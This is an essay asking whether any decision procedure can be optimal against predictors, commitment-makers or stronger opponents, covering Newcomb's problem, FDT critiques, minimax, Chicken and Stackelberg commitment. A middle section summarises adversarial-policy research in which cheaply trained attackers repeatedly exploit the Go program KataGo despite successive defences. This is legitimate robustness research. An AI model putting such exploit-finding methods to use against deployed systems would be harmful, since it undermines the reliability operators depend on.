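# Can Any Decision Theory Be Optimal Against Equal or Stronger Opponents?

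## What "optimal" and "stronger opponent" can mean

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Game theory studies situations in which the result depends on the choices of several agents. Both fields usually judge a choice by its expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. When an opponent can predict an agent's choice, commit to its own beforehand, or out-compute the agent, the agent's payoff depends partly on what kind of decision-maker it is, because the opponent reacts to that. A decision procedure is a complete rule that maps every situation an agent may face to an action or to probabilities over actions. The question is whether any decision procedure can still be the best one to have against such opponents.

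The answer depends heavily on what "optimal" and "stronger" mean. People use "optimal" for at least five properties of a procedure, and "stronger" for at least four advantages an opponent can have.

### Games and their vocabulary

A two-player game consists of the players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every pair of strategies. The payoffs cover everything a player cares about, so if Row is fond of Column, that fondness is already in Row's numbers. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give it these payoffs, with Row's first in each cell:

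| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player using a pure strategy chooses one option with certainty, while a player using a mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities, for example by tossing a coin. A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against a particular strategy of the opponent. If Column cooperates with probability p, Row expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting. Defecting yields exactly 1 more at every value of p, so it is Row's best response to anything Column might do.

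One strategy dominates another if its payoff is never lower, whatever the opponent does, and is sometimes higher. Defecting dominates cooperating here. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. The only one in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 2. Row's security level, the highest expected payoff Row can guarantee whatever Column does, is also 1, because defecting always gives Row at least 1 and any chance of cooperating lowers the payoff Row can guarantee.

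All of this holds p fixed while Row's choice varies. That is uncontroversial when Column is a stranger, but contentious when Column is a copy of Row. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents. Because the agents must act alike, payoffs of 0 and 3 are impossible, and each agent gets 2 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agents should cooperate. Many decision theorists reply that defecting is rational even then, because neither agent's act affects the other's.

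### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Philosophers usually argue the point using a puzzle about a single agent and a predictor, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) states it as follows. A transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. The predictor has already left. Should the agent take one box or two?

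An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it would cause. Taking A cannot change what is in B. If q is the probability that B is full, taking only B is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This is the same dominance argument as in the prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, or "two-boxes", and typically gets $1,000 because the predictor foresees this choice. Soares and Fallenstein reject CDT but still describe it as the academic standard.

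Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by what it is evidence for. Given that the agent takes only B, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent one-boxes, and the predictor need not be impressive for that: with these amounts, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough. The usual complaint against EDT is the smoking lesion, an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The standard version of EDT has the agent give up smoking, because smoking would be bad news, although giving it up protects nobody. (Some defenders of EDT have refined the theory so that the agent smokes, at the price of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as well.)

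Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family that includes timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT). Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* states its principle as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, though neither causes the other's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares think of the agent and the predictor's model of the agent in the same way. An LDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because a different output from its procedure would go with a different prediction. It smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion doesn't run a model of its decision procedure. In the updateless versions, the agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present information. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example,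 a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will rescue a dying traveller only if she expects the traveller to pay her $1,000 once in town. She leaves CDT and EDT agents in the desert because they would see no reason to pay after reaching town, but she rescues an LDT agent because it would pay.

FDT is seriously incomplete. To compare its options, the agent has to work out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, though a technical one. The philosopher William MacAskill is harsher in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, calling FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

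### Five senses of "optimal"

The strongest claim one could make for a procedure is that it is uniformly best, meaning that it does at least as well as every other procedure against every opponent. In the table above, defecting is uniformly best if no opponent's strategy depends on who they are playing. This changes if the opponents include one who cooperates exactly with those she correctly expects to cooperate. Against her, cooperators get 2 and defectors get 1. Against an opponent who always defects, cooperators get 0 and defectors get 1. Neither plain cooperation nor plain defection is best against both opponents. A procedure that recognises which opponent it has met could be, so much depends on what an agent can find out about its opponent.

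A more modest aim is the security level, the highest payoff a player can guarantee without knowing anything about the opponent. In finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the minimax theorem implies that the opponent can keep the player's expected payoff from exceeding this level. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with this aim defects, which guarantees 1 but may give up the chance of getting 2 from mutual cooperation.

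Optimal can also mean a best response to a known opponent. This meaning is clear when the opponent is simple but ambiguous when the opponent is a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the best response to the prediction already made, while taking only box B is the best response to the predictor's rule, which is to fill B for one-boxers. Much of the dispute over the problem is about which of the two the agent should respond to.

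A procedure can also be optimal in the sense of being undominated across a class of opponents, meaning that no rival procedure does at least as well against all of them and better against some. This is a weak property, and many procedures can share it. For example, if an agent cannot tell apart the two opponents described above, neither plain cooperation nor plain defection dominates the other.

Finally, a decision procedure can be called optimal if its user would not want to replace it. CDT fails this test, as Soares and Fallenstein show with an agent who is about to be copied and then play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, the agent can see that it would earn 2 if it rewrote itself first, but only 1 if it and its copy both used CDT, so by its own standards it should stop using CDT. Once the copy exists, the same standards favor keeping CDT, because the copy's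 choice now appears causally independent of the agent's. This kind of stability is attractive, but each procedure is judged by its own standards, so a poor procedure with poor standards could pass.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in this sense on the problems they consider fair. They also say they do not know whether it is optimal among decision theories, or even how to define optimality formally.

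### Four ways to be stronger

An opponent may be stronger because it is better at prediction and can act on an accurate forecast of the agent's choice. It may have more computing power, which lets it search more possibilities or run the agent's own decision procedure. It may commit first, so that the agent must take its behaviour as given when choosing. Or it may be more patient, putting more weight on later payoffs and accepting losses now that a less patient player would not.

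Examples often combine these advantages, but an opponent can easily have one without the others. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. She has no model of anyone's reasoning and does almost no computing, but she can still create a Newcomb problem because she needs only to beat chance. He argues that FDT would favour two-boxing in that case, since nothing in her method resembles the agent's algorithm. A vending machine commits to a price without forecasting anything. When two people haggle over a sum that shrinks each day, the more patient one has the advantage, even if the other is a much better mathematician.

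More computing power can hurt an agent. The forum discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* concerns a predictor who can forecast only agents below a certain complexity, so an agent may lose because it is too sophisticated for her to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version of Death in Damascus in which Death perfectly forecasts which of two cities a traveller will be in and waits there. But a traveller who decides by a truly random coin still escapes half the time. Calling an opponent "stronger" therefore always requires saying in what respect.

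### Fair problems

Any decision theory will lose if somebody sets out to punish its followers. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT and nothing to anyone else, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can beat all its rivals everywhere. Their claim for FDT covers only fair problems, where payoffs depend only on the agent's actual or predicted choices, not on how it reaches them. In the example from the Alignment Forum's entry *fair problem class*, it is fair to pay $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y, but unfair to pay the $10 only to agents who chose X because it comes first in the alphabet. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, since the predictor rewards everyone who predictably leaves box A behind, whatever their reasons.

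The restriction is sensible up to a point. If someone fines the followers of a theory for following it, their losses are no evidence that the theory is bad at making decisions. But much depends on the definition, and the two camps read it differently. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique based on his referee report for a journal, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a causal decision theorist can deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoff depends on the contents of box B as well as on the choice, and the agent doesn't control those contents.

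Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* illustrates the same disagreement with a predictor that bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up a certain $20 bill. An LDT agent leaves the bill and a CDT agent takes it. To the CDT agent the set-up looks fair, because the bombing is past and the same physical act now brings anyone the same payoff. To the LDT agent it looks unfair, because the predictor penalises the same behaviour when it comes from one algorithm but not another. Both agents apply the same definition of fairness but disagree about what a choice controls. That was the original dispute, so an appeal to fairness cannot settle it.

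There is also no agreed formal criterion. One participant in the forum discussion had found three classes of problems that were fair to UDT, including programs with access to an oracle that determines whether any given program halts, but had not found such a class made of ordinary programs. Another doubted that the exercise was useful and preferred to look for the procedure with the best trade-offs across the problems agents will actually face.

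### Acts or whole procedures

The two sides also disagree about whether a decision theory should judge procedures or acts. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can release a secret that would cost the agent $1,000,000 and demands $1,000 to keep it quiet. She is an excellent predictor and makes the threat only if she expects payment, but 0.09% of the time she wrongly expects it from someone who will refuse. A procedure of paying always attracts the threat and loses $1,000. A procedure of refusing loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average. Refusing is therefore the better procedure, but once the agent has received the threat, it is a much worse act than paying.

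Schwarz thinks that refusing at that point is insane. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", he writes. He grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT. But he rejects this test and would rather ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. An agent can also refuse blackmailers without giving up CDT, if it has a sense of pride and prefers ruin to submission.

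MacAskill argues against FDT with a case that isolates the act. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she predicted the agent would take Right, and she left a note saying so. Nobody will ever predict this agent again. An FDT agent takes Left. Judged as a policy, this carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death and otherwise saves $100, which is worthwhile for anyone who values their life at less than about $10²⁶. Judged as an act, it is terrible, because the agent knows that taking Left will kill it. MacAskill proposes that any decision theory should require an agent who is certain of its circumstances and of each option's payoff to take the option with the highest payoff.

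Both calculations are sound, but they evaluate different things, and MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares shift between them. He separates a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, just as checkmate defines winning at chess but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb about openings and rooks. So a causal decision theorist can hold that two-boxing is the right act and still agree that a disposition to one-box is worth having. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and lists eight readings of "better decision theory" that do not all favour the same theory. If a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, the prediction need no longer match the choice and two-boxing would win, but if one compares the agents who exist, the one-boxers are richer. When an opponent reacts to procedures, it makes sense on either view of rational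 acts to ask which procedure is best to have.

Some people try to reconcile LDT with CDT by suggesting that LDT is really a theory of commitment. On this reading, LDT covers what an agent should have bound itself to do, CDT covers what an unbound agent should do now, and the two need not conflict. Even a CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing if it could do so before the prediction. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned as EDT requires. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million is there, and many agreed that this argument held even with both boxes transparent, where an EDT agent takes both. Defenders of LDT tend to resist the commitment reading. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes an organisation whose code never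 gives in to blackmail and whose creators call that code "simply rational", with no suggestion that it is usefully irrational.

They also have a technical reason to resist, because the commitments a CDT agent would make cover too few cases. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who copies an agent's original source code before the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself. The researcher then uses the old code to predict how the agent would respond to a threat, and decides whether to threaten $150 million of damage unless it pays $100 million. A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the copy would do, so it doesn't rewrite itself, and it pays. An LDT agent treats its own decision and the copy's as a single output, commits to refusing, and never receives the threat. If LDT is a theory of commitment, it allows a commitment to be effective even against a predictor who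 examined the agent before it committed.

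## Matching pennies and Go: what a guarantee in a zero-sum game gives

The best case for a procedure that holds up against every opponent comes from zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. In his minimax theorem of 1928, John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value v. The first player has a strategy, possibly mixed, that earns at least v on average whatever the second player does, and the second player has one that keeps the first player's average winnings to at most v. The first player's security level is therefore exactly v.

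### A guarantee that needs no knowledge of the opponent

In matching pennies, Row and Column each choose heads or tails and reveal their choices together. Row wins 1 from Column if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If Row shows heads with probability p, Row's expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 when Column shows heads and 1 − 2p when Column shows tails. One of these amounts is negative unless p = ½, and a Column who has worked out p will make the choice that gives Row the negative one. By tossing a fair coin, Row can expect 0 against any opponent. Column can hold Row to 0 in the same way, so the value of the game is 0.

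An opponent's usual advantages don't help Column here. Row can safely announce the strategy beforehand, so it doesn't matter who commits first. Even with unlimited computing power and a perfect model of Row's mind, Column can learn only that Row is about to toss a coin. Playing more rounds doesn't help either, because Row's expected payoff is 0 in every round.

### When the opponent foresees the coin

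Row's fair coin guarantees an expected payoff of 0 against an opponent who knows the odds of the toss, but not against one who can predict how it will land. Suppose Column forecasts Row's choice with accuracy a, where a is at least ½, and shows the opposite side. Row then wins with probability 1 − a, so its expected payoff is 1 − 2a. Row's average loss per round is 0 if Column is right 50% of the time, 0.2 at 60%, 0.98 at 99% and 1 at 100%. A biased coin wouldn't help, because Column could still follow the forecast and win with probability a, or exploit the bias if that won more often. The fair coin is still Row's best strategy, but it now guarantees only 1 − 2a.

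This doesn't contradict the minimax theorem, which assumes that Column's choice is independent of how Row's coin lands. If Column can forecast the toss, they are playing a different game, in which Column learns something about Row's choice before moving. The guarantee therefore depends on how unpredictable Row's source of randomness is to Column. Many computer programs generate random numbers with a formula whose output depends entirely on a starting number, and an opponent who knows both the formula and the starting number can calculate every toss.

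### Death in Damascus and the price of a coin

Philosophers discuss the same problem using Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo after Death has predicted his choice and arranged to meet him in the predicted city. CDT gives him unstable advice. Once he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think Death is there, and since his choice can't move Death, Damascus looks better. If he switches to Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason.

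A coin toss that Death can't foresee would still save the traveller half the time, but in "Dicing with Death" (2014) Arif Ahmed made him pay for it. In Lu's *On Dicing with Death*, survival is worth 10 and death 0, and a merchant charges a small fee Δ to toss the coin. Death can foresee whether the traveller will accept the offer but not how the coin will land. Let q be the traveller's probability that Death is in Aleppo. Under CDT, Aleppo is worth 10(1 − q), Damascus is worth 10q, and the toss is worth 5 − Δ. The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more, and the toss is never the best option, however small the fee.

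Ahmed considers this a decisive counterexample to CDT. If Death correctly predicts 99% of choices made without the coin, a traveller who picks a city himself has a 1% chance of survival, worth 0.1, and EDT would have him pay up to 4.9 for the coin. Lu defends CDT by arguing that the story is incomplete until somebody explains how Death can predict people so well but not a coin. He thinks that trying to explain this makes the intuition in favour of paying much less clear, and that CDT can perhaps accept the odd-looking verdict. But at least one explanation seems coherent: Death could be a superb judge of character who can forecast what people will decide but not radioactive decay. About half the travellers who pay for the coin would then survive, while nearly all who don't pay would die. Paying is clearly the better policy, and a causal decision theorist has to appeal to the distinction between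 a good policy and a good act.

Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* considers a version of this case in which the chance process is in the traveller's own mind and Death may be able to foresee its outcome. He assumes that defenders of CDT should want an act to be ratifiable, meaning that it still has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. Neither city is ratifiable. The traveller might instead stay perfectly undecided and let chance determine where he goes. If death is worth −10 and survival 0, then in a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms this indecision is worth the average of the two options, −5. Each city also looks worth −5 to an undecided traveller, so he has no reason to change his mind. But if Death foresees how the indecision will resolve, the traveller is certain to die, and indecision is worth −10. He still doesn't know where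 Death is waiting, so deciding on either city looks worth −5. Indecision is then not ratifiable either, which leaves the traveller with no ratifiable option.

A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium however the options are defined. The commenter also said that defenders of this kind of CDT shouldn't count indecision as an option, because the theory would then both require and forbid it. Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't a further option, but replied that any theory that recommends it has to count the penalties for being undecided. The dispute depends on the assumption that failed in matching pennies. An undecided traveller's prospects are the average of his options only if Death's location is independent of how the indecision resolves.

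Schwarz also describes a Death who predicts the results of indecision perfectly but predicts straight decisions correctly only 60% of the time. A traveller who simply picks a city has a 40% chance of survival, although he will believe that the other city would have given him 60%. Schwarz finds it tempting to recommend picking one, but isn't sure what a defender of CDT should say. If we compare procedures, simply picking is better, because indecision gives the traveller no chance of survival. The difficulty comes from requiring the chosen act to look best after the agent has chosen it.

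Insisting on stability can also lead to bad outcomes. In Schwarz's "Dionysos in Damascus", a traveller chooses between Aleppo, Damascus and Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably foreseen the choice. If he expected Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet the traveller there for an unpleasant orgy, worth −1, and a traveller who goes to the other of those two cities escapes with 0. If he expected Homs, he will gas Aleppo and Damascus, which makes either of them worth −25. Another god tortures anyone who comes to Homs, which is worth −20 if Dionysos expected the traveller there and −10 otherwise. Homs is the only ratifiable choice, and it also has the best guarantee, since its worst outcome is −20 rather than −25. Yet a traveller who heads for Aleppo will probably suffer nothing worse than the orgy. Playing for the security level makes sense when the opponent gains whatever the player loses, but it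 can be far too pessimistic in other games.

### Safe play against weak opponents

Even in a zero-sum game, a strategy with a guarantee isn't necessarily the best one against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option a third of the time has an expected score of 0 against everyone, including opponents who play badly. Suppose an opponent plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Always playing paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 a round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every time.

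| Strategy | Payoff per round against 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | Payoff per round against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 |

A player can also compromise, for instance by playing paper in a fraction w of rounds and mixing equally in the rest. This earns 0.25w against the biased opponent and loses w against one who always plays scissors. The usual measure of such risk is exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response, averaged over the players. It is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The paper also warns that testing against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which beat those opponents but can be exploited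 by others.

The computer scientists Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm study whether a player can exploit a weak opponent and keep the guarantee, a problem known as safe opponent exploitation. Their answer depends on whether an opponent can make what they call gifts. Rock-paper-scissors allows none. Suppose Row mixes equally except after a certain run of play, when Row favours paper. Column can play scissors then and mix equally the rest of the time. Column then expects to gain after that run and break even otherwise, so Row no longer has a guarantee of 0. Row can't offset the risk with earlier winnings either, because those came from luck, and Row's expected payoff in those rounds was 0.

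If we give Column a fourth option, surrender, which pays Row 1 whatever Row does, the value of the game is still 0 because Column should never use it. If Column surrenders anyway, Row is 1 ahead of the guarantee and can risk that 1 by playing paper in the next round. At worst, Row loses it and is back at 0. In this game, Row can safely exploit Column's mistakes by risking up to the amount it has already gained from them.

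Recent poker programs are designed to do both without this kind of accounting. *StratFormer* (2026) presents a program that models its opponent as it plays. It gained an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard forced bet) per hand against 12 test opponents, with its best results against the most reckless, including a gain of 0.821 against one of them. It lost 0.050 per hand to equilibrium play. A version trained only for best responses, without the two-phase training, had a similar average gain but lost 0.101 to equilibrium play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) also reports large gains against weak opponents and competitive results against equilibrium strategies. These results are encouraging, but a small loss to an equilibrium player is weak evidence of safety. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper breaks even against someone who mixes equally, but loses every round to someone who always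 plays scissors. A harder test would be an opponent trained specifically to beat the program.

### Go programs and their exploiters

Researchers have run that test on Go. Go is zero-sum, and rules against repeating a position keep it finite, so an optimal strategy exists. But nobody can compute it, because there are about 10¹⁷² possible positions. The strongest programs learn mainly by playing against themselves. Idealised versions of this training provably converge to an equilibrium, which might suggest that a program far better than any human is close to unexploitable.

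*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a successful attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The attacking program started from random play and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, facing progressively stronger versions. It could run KataGo's network on any position to forecast the reply, but could not inspect the network's weights.

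Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. This attack may have depended on a quirk of the scoring rules used in computer Go, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it in all 1,000 test games. So Wang and colleagues added the restriction and trained a second attacker, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. In the results below, a "visit" is one step of KataGo's search. KataGo had the restriction on passing in the top two rows but not in the others.

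| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but KataGo still lost most of its games against the attacker at that setting. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for much of the game, often until one move before the attacker captured the ring.

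The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. As in rock-paper-scissors, strength here is not transitive, so no single ranking predicts who will beat whom. This was a surprise because earlier work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

The attacker won mainly because it had a good model of one fixed opponent. Such a model would be useless against an optimal strategy, just as a model of Row's mind is useless when Row tosses a fair coin. The same attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained against. But Leela Zero had the same weakness as KataGo. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it unaided to beat both of those programs. He also won more than 90% of his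 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which is enormous.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings of stones. KataGo soon became almost immune to the original attacker, but not to new ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. A retrained ring attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had practised on such positions. It won 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project. The developer then added examples of this attack to the training, but another ring attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. A different kind of attacker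 won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped it from recapturing.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender beat every attacker from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Training that attacker took 26% as much computation as training the defender. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% as much, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A ring attacker still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

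Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and in the nine-round experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a similar result for mixed networks. It tested one in 720 games from 24 openings, and the original ring attacker's success rate fell from about 70% to 24%. But that attacker was also fixed, so the result doesn't show how well a new one would do.

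KataGo's developer offered an explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*. Rings of stones can vary in size, connections, the state of the groups inside them and many other ways, so the number of combinations is vast. They rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, so it gets too little practice to learn them well, and each attacker finds one or two of the many remaining flaws. Self-play does little to prepare a program for positions that its own style never produces, but a minimax guarantee has to cover every position an opponent can bring about.

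These experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo is still stronger than any human in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a July 2026 match, but only with a two-stone handicap in his favor. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that before the match he called winning an even game against AI "currently impossible".

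Exploiters still do well in other games. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that programs closely matched head to head were 28 percentage points apart against an opponent that learned to exploit them, although it ran each test only once. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. had both hoped that training against a whole population of strategies might be safer than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. They produced players harder to exploit than one trained by a single-player method, but a newly trained exploiter learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

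## Chicken: when a credible commitment beats a good predictor

In matching pennies, Row can announce the fair coin in advance without losing anything, but Row gains nothing by it either. An announcement can be worth much more when the players' interests are only partly opposed. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. These are the payoffs, with Row's first in each cell:

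| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, and swerving is the best response to one who goes straight, so the game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies. Each driver prefers the one in which the other gives way. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If Column goes straight with probability q, Row expects 1 − 11q from going straight and −q from swerving, and the two are equal when q is 1/10. In this equilibrium, each driver goes straight a tenth of the time and expects −0.1, and they crash in one game out of a hundred. Row's security level, which comes from always swerving, is −1, the same as the loser's payoff.

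### Winning by giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling studied situations like this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the preface to a later edition, Schelling (1980) recalls a scholar of nuclear strategy and arms control who had assumed that conflict and common interest were essentially separable, but learned from the book that they need not be. Both drivers in Chicken want to avoid a crash, and each can exploit the other's wish to do so.

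In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recounts that he hit on his central idea as a graduate student. He thought that power over an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself, so that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". Suppose Row throws the steering wheel out of the window while Column is watching. Row can no longer swerve, so Column has to choose between −1 and −10, and swerves. Row now has one option fewer and gets 1. An ideally rational agent with no opponent would never gain by losing an option, because it could leave the option unused. But Column reacts to what Row might do, and the possibility that Row will swerve encourages Column to go straight.

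Van Damme and Hurkens (1993) point out in *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing* that the simplest of Schelling's commitments amounts to taking the first move. Economists call the highest payoff the first mover can get by committing to an action, given that the second mover then makes its best response, the Stackelberg payoff. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market in which one firm sets its output before the other. In Chicken, Row gets −1 by committing to swerve, because Column then goes straight, and 1 by committing to go straight, because Column then swerves. Row's Stackelberg payoff is therefore 1, the most either player can get in this game.

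Moving first can be a disadvantage if the player has to commit to a single action, such as heads in matching pennies. But *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, except in games with special ties in the payoffs. In Chicken, Row gains nothing more from being able to commit to a mixed strategy, because committing to go straight already gets Row the maximum payoff.

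A commitment is credible if the other side has good reason to believe it will hold. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, take two conditions from Schelling: the commitment must be irreversible, and the rival must learn of it reliably. Throwing out the steering wheel fails the first condition if the driver has a spare, and the second if Column is looking at the radio. Sincerity isn't enough. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have made threats they meant and then changed their minds "when the chips were down". The second condition also gives Column a defence, because Row has no reason to throw the wheel away if Row can see that Column is wearing a blindfold.

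### A predictor who yields to its own forecast

Now suppose Row keeps the steering wheel and Column is a predictor. Column forecasts Row's move correctly with probability p, whichever move Row makes, and plays the best response to the forecast. If Row goes straight, Column swerves with probability p and Row gets 1. Otherwise they crash and Row gets −10. Row's expected payoff from going straight is therefore p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10. If Row swerves, Column goes straight with probability p and Row gets −1. Otherwise both swerve and Row gets 0. Row's expected payoff from swerving is therefore −p. Going straight is better when 11p − 10 is greater than −p, or when p is above 5/6 (about 83%).

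| Column's accuracy | Row's payoff from going straight | Row's payoff from swerving | Column's payoff if Row makes the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| 99% | 0.89 | −0.99 | −1.09 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −1 |

If Row knows how accurate Column's forecasts are, Column's expected payoff rises with accuracy until accuracy reaches 5/6. Just above 5/6, Row switches to going straight, and Column's expected payoff drops from about 0.83 to −2.5. Greater accuracy then helps Column avoid crashes, but even perfect accuracy raises its payoff only to −1. Column therefore does better with 80% accuracy than with perfect accuracy.

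The threshold rises with the severity of the crash. If each driver loses c in a crash instead of 10, Row does better by going straight when p is above c/(c + 2). If c is 100, Row should go straight only if Column predicts correctly more than 98% of the time.

Column can learn from a good forecast that Row will go straight, just as it could from seeing Row throw out the steering wheel. But the forecast doesn't stop Row from swerving. If Row plans to go straight but would lose nerve at the last moment, an accurate predictor will foresee the swerve.

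These calculations treat Row's choice as evidence of what Column has foreseen, as EDT does. An LDT agent would agree with them if Column forecasts by modelling its decision procedure. A CDT agent takes the forecast as already fixed, and its choice depends on what it expects to do. If it expects to swerve, it concludes that Column is probably going straight, so swerving looks best. If it expects to go straight, it concludes that Column will probably swerve, and going straight looks best if p is above 90%. Above that threshold, each choice looks best once the agent has settled on it, whereas neither did in Death in Damascus. CDT alone doesn't tell the agent which to settle on. When p is between 5/6 and 90%, only swerving still looks best once the agent has settled on it, although going straight has the higher expected payoff as a policy. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would gladly bind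 itself beforehand, in this case to going straight.

### If the predictor never yields

All of this assumes that Column best-responds to the forecast. If Column has instead committed to going straight whatever it foresees, and Row knows this, Row can only choose between −10 for going straight and −1 for swerving. Row swerves, and Column gets 1 without using the forecast.

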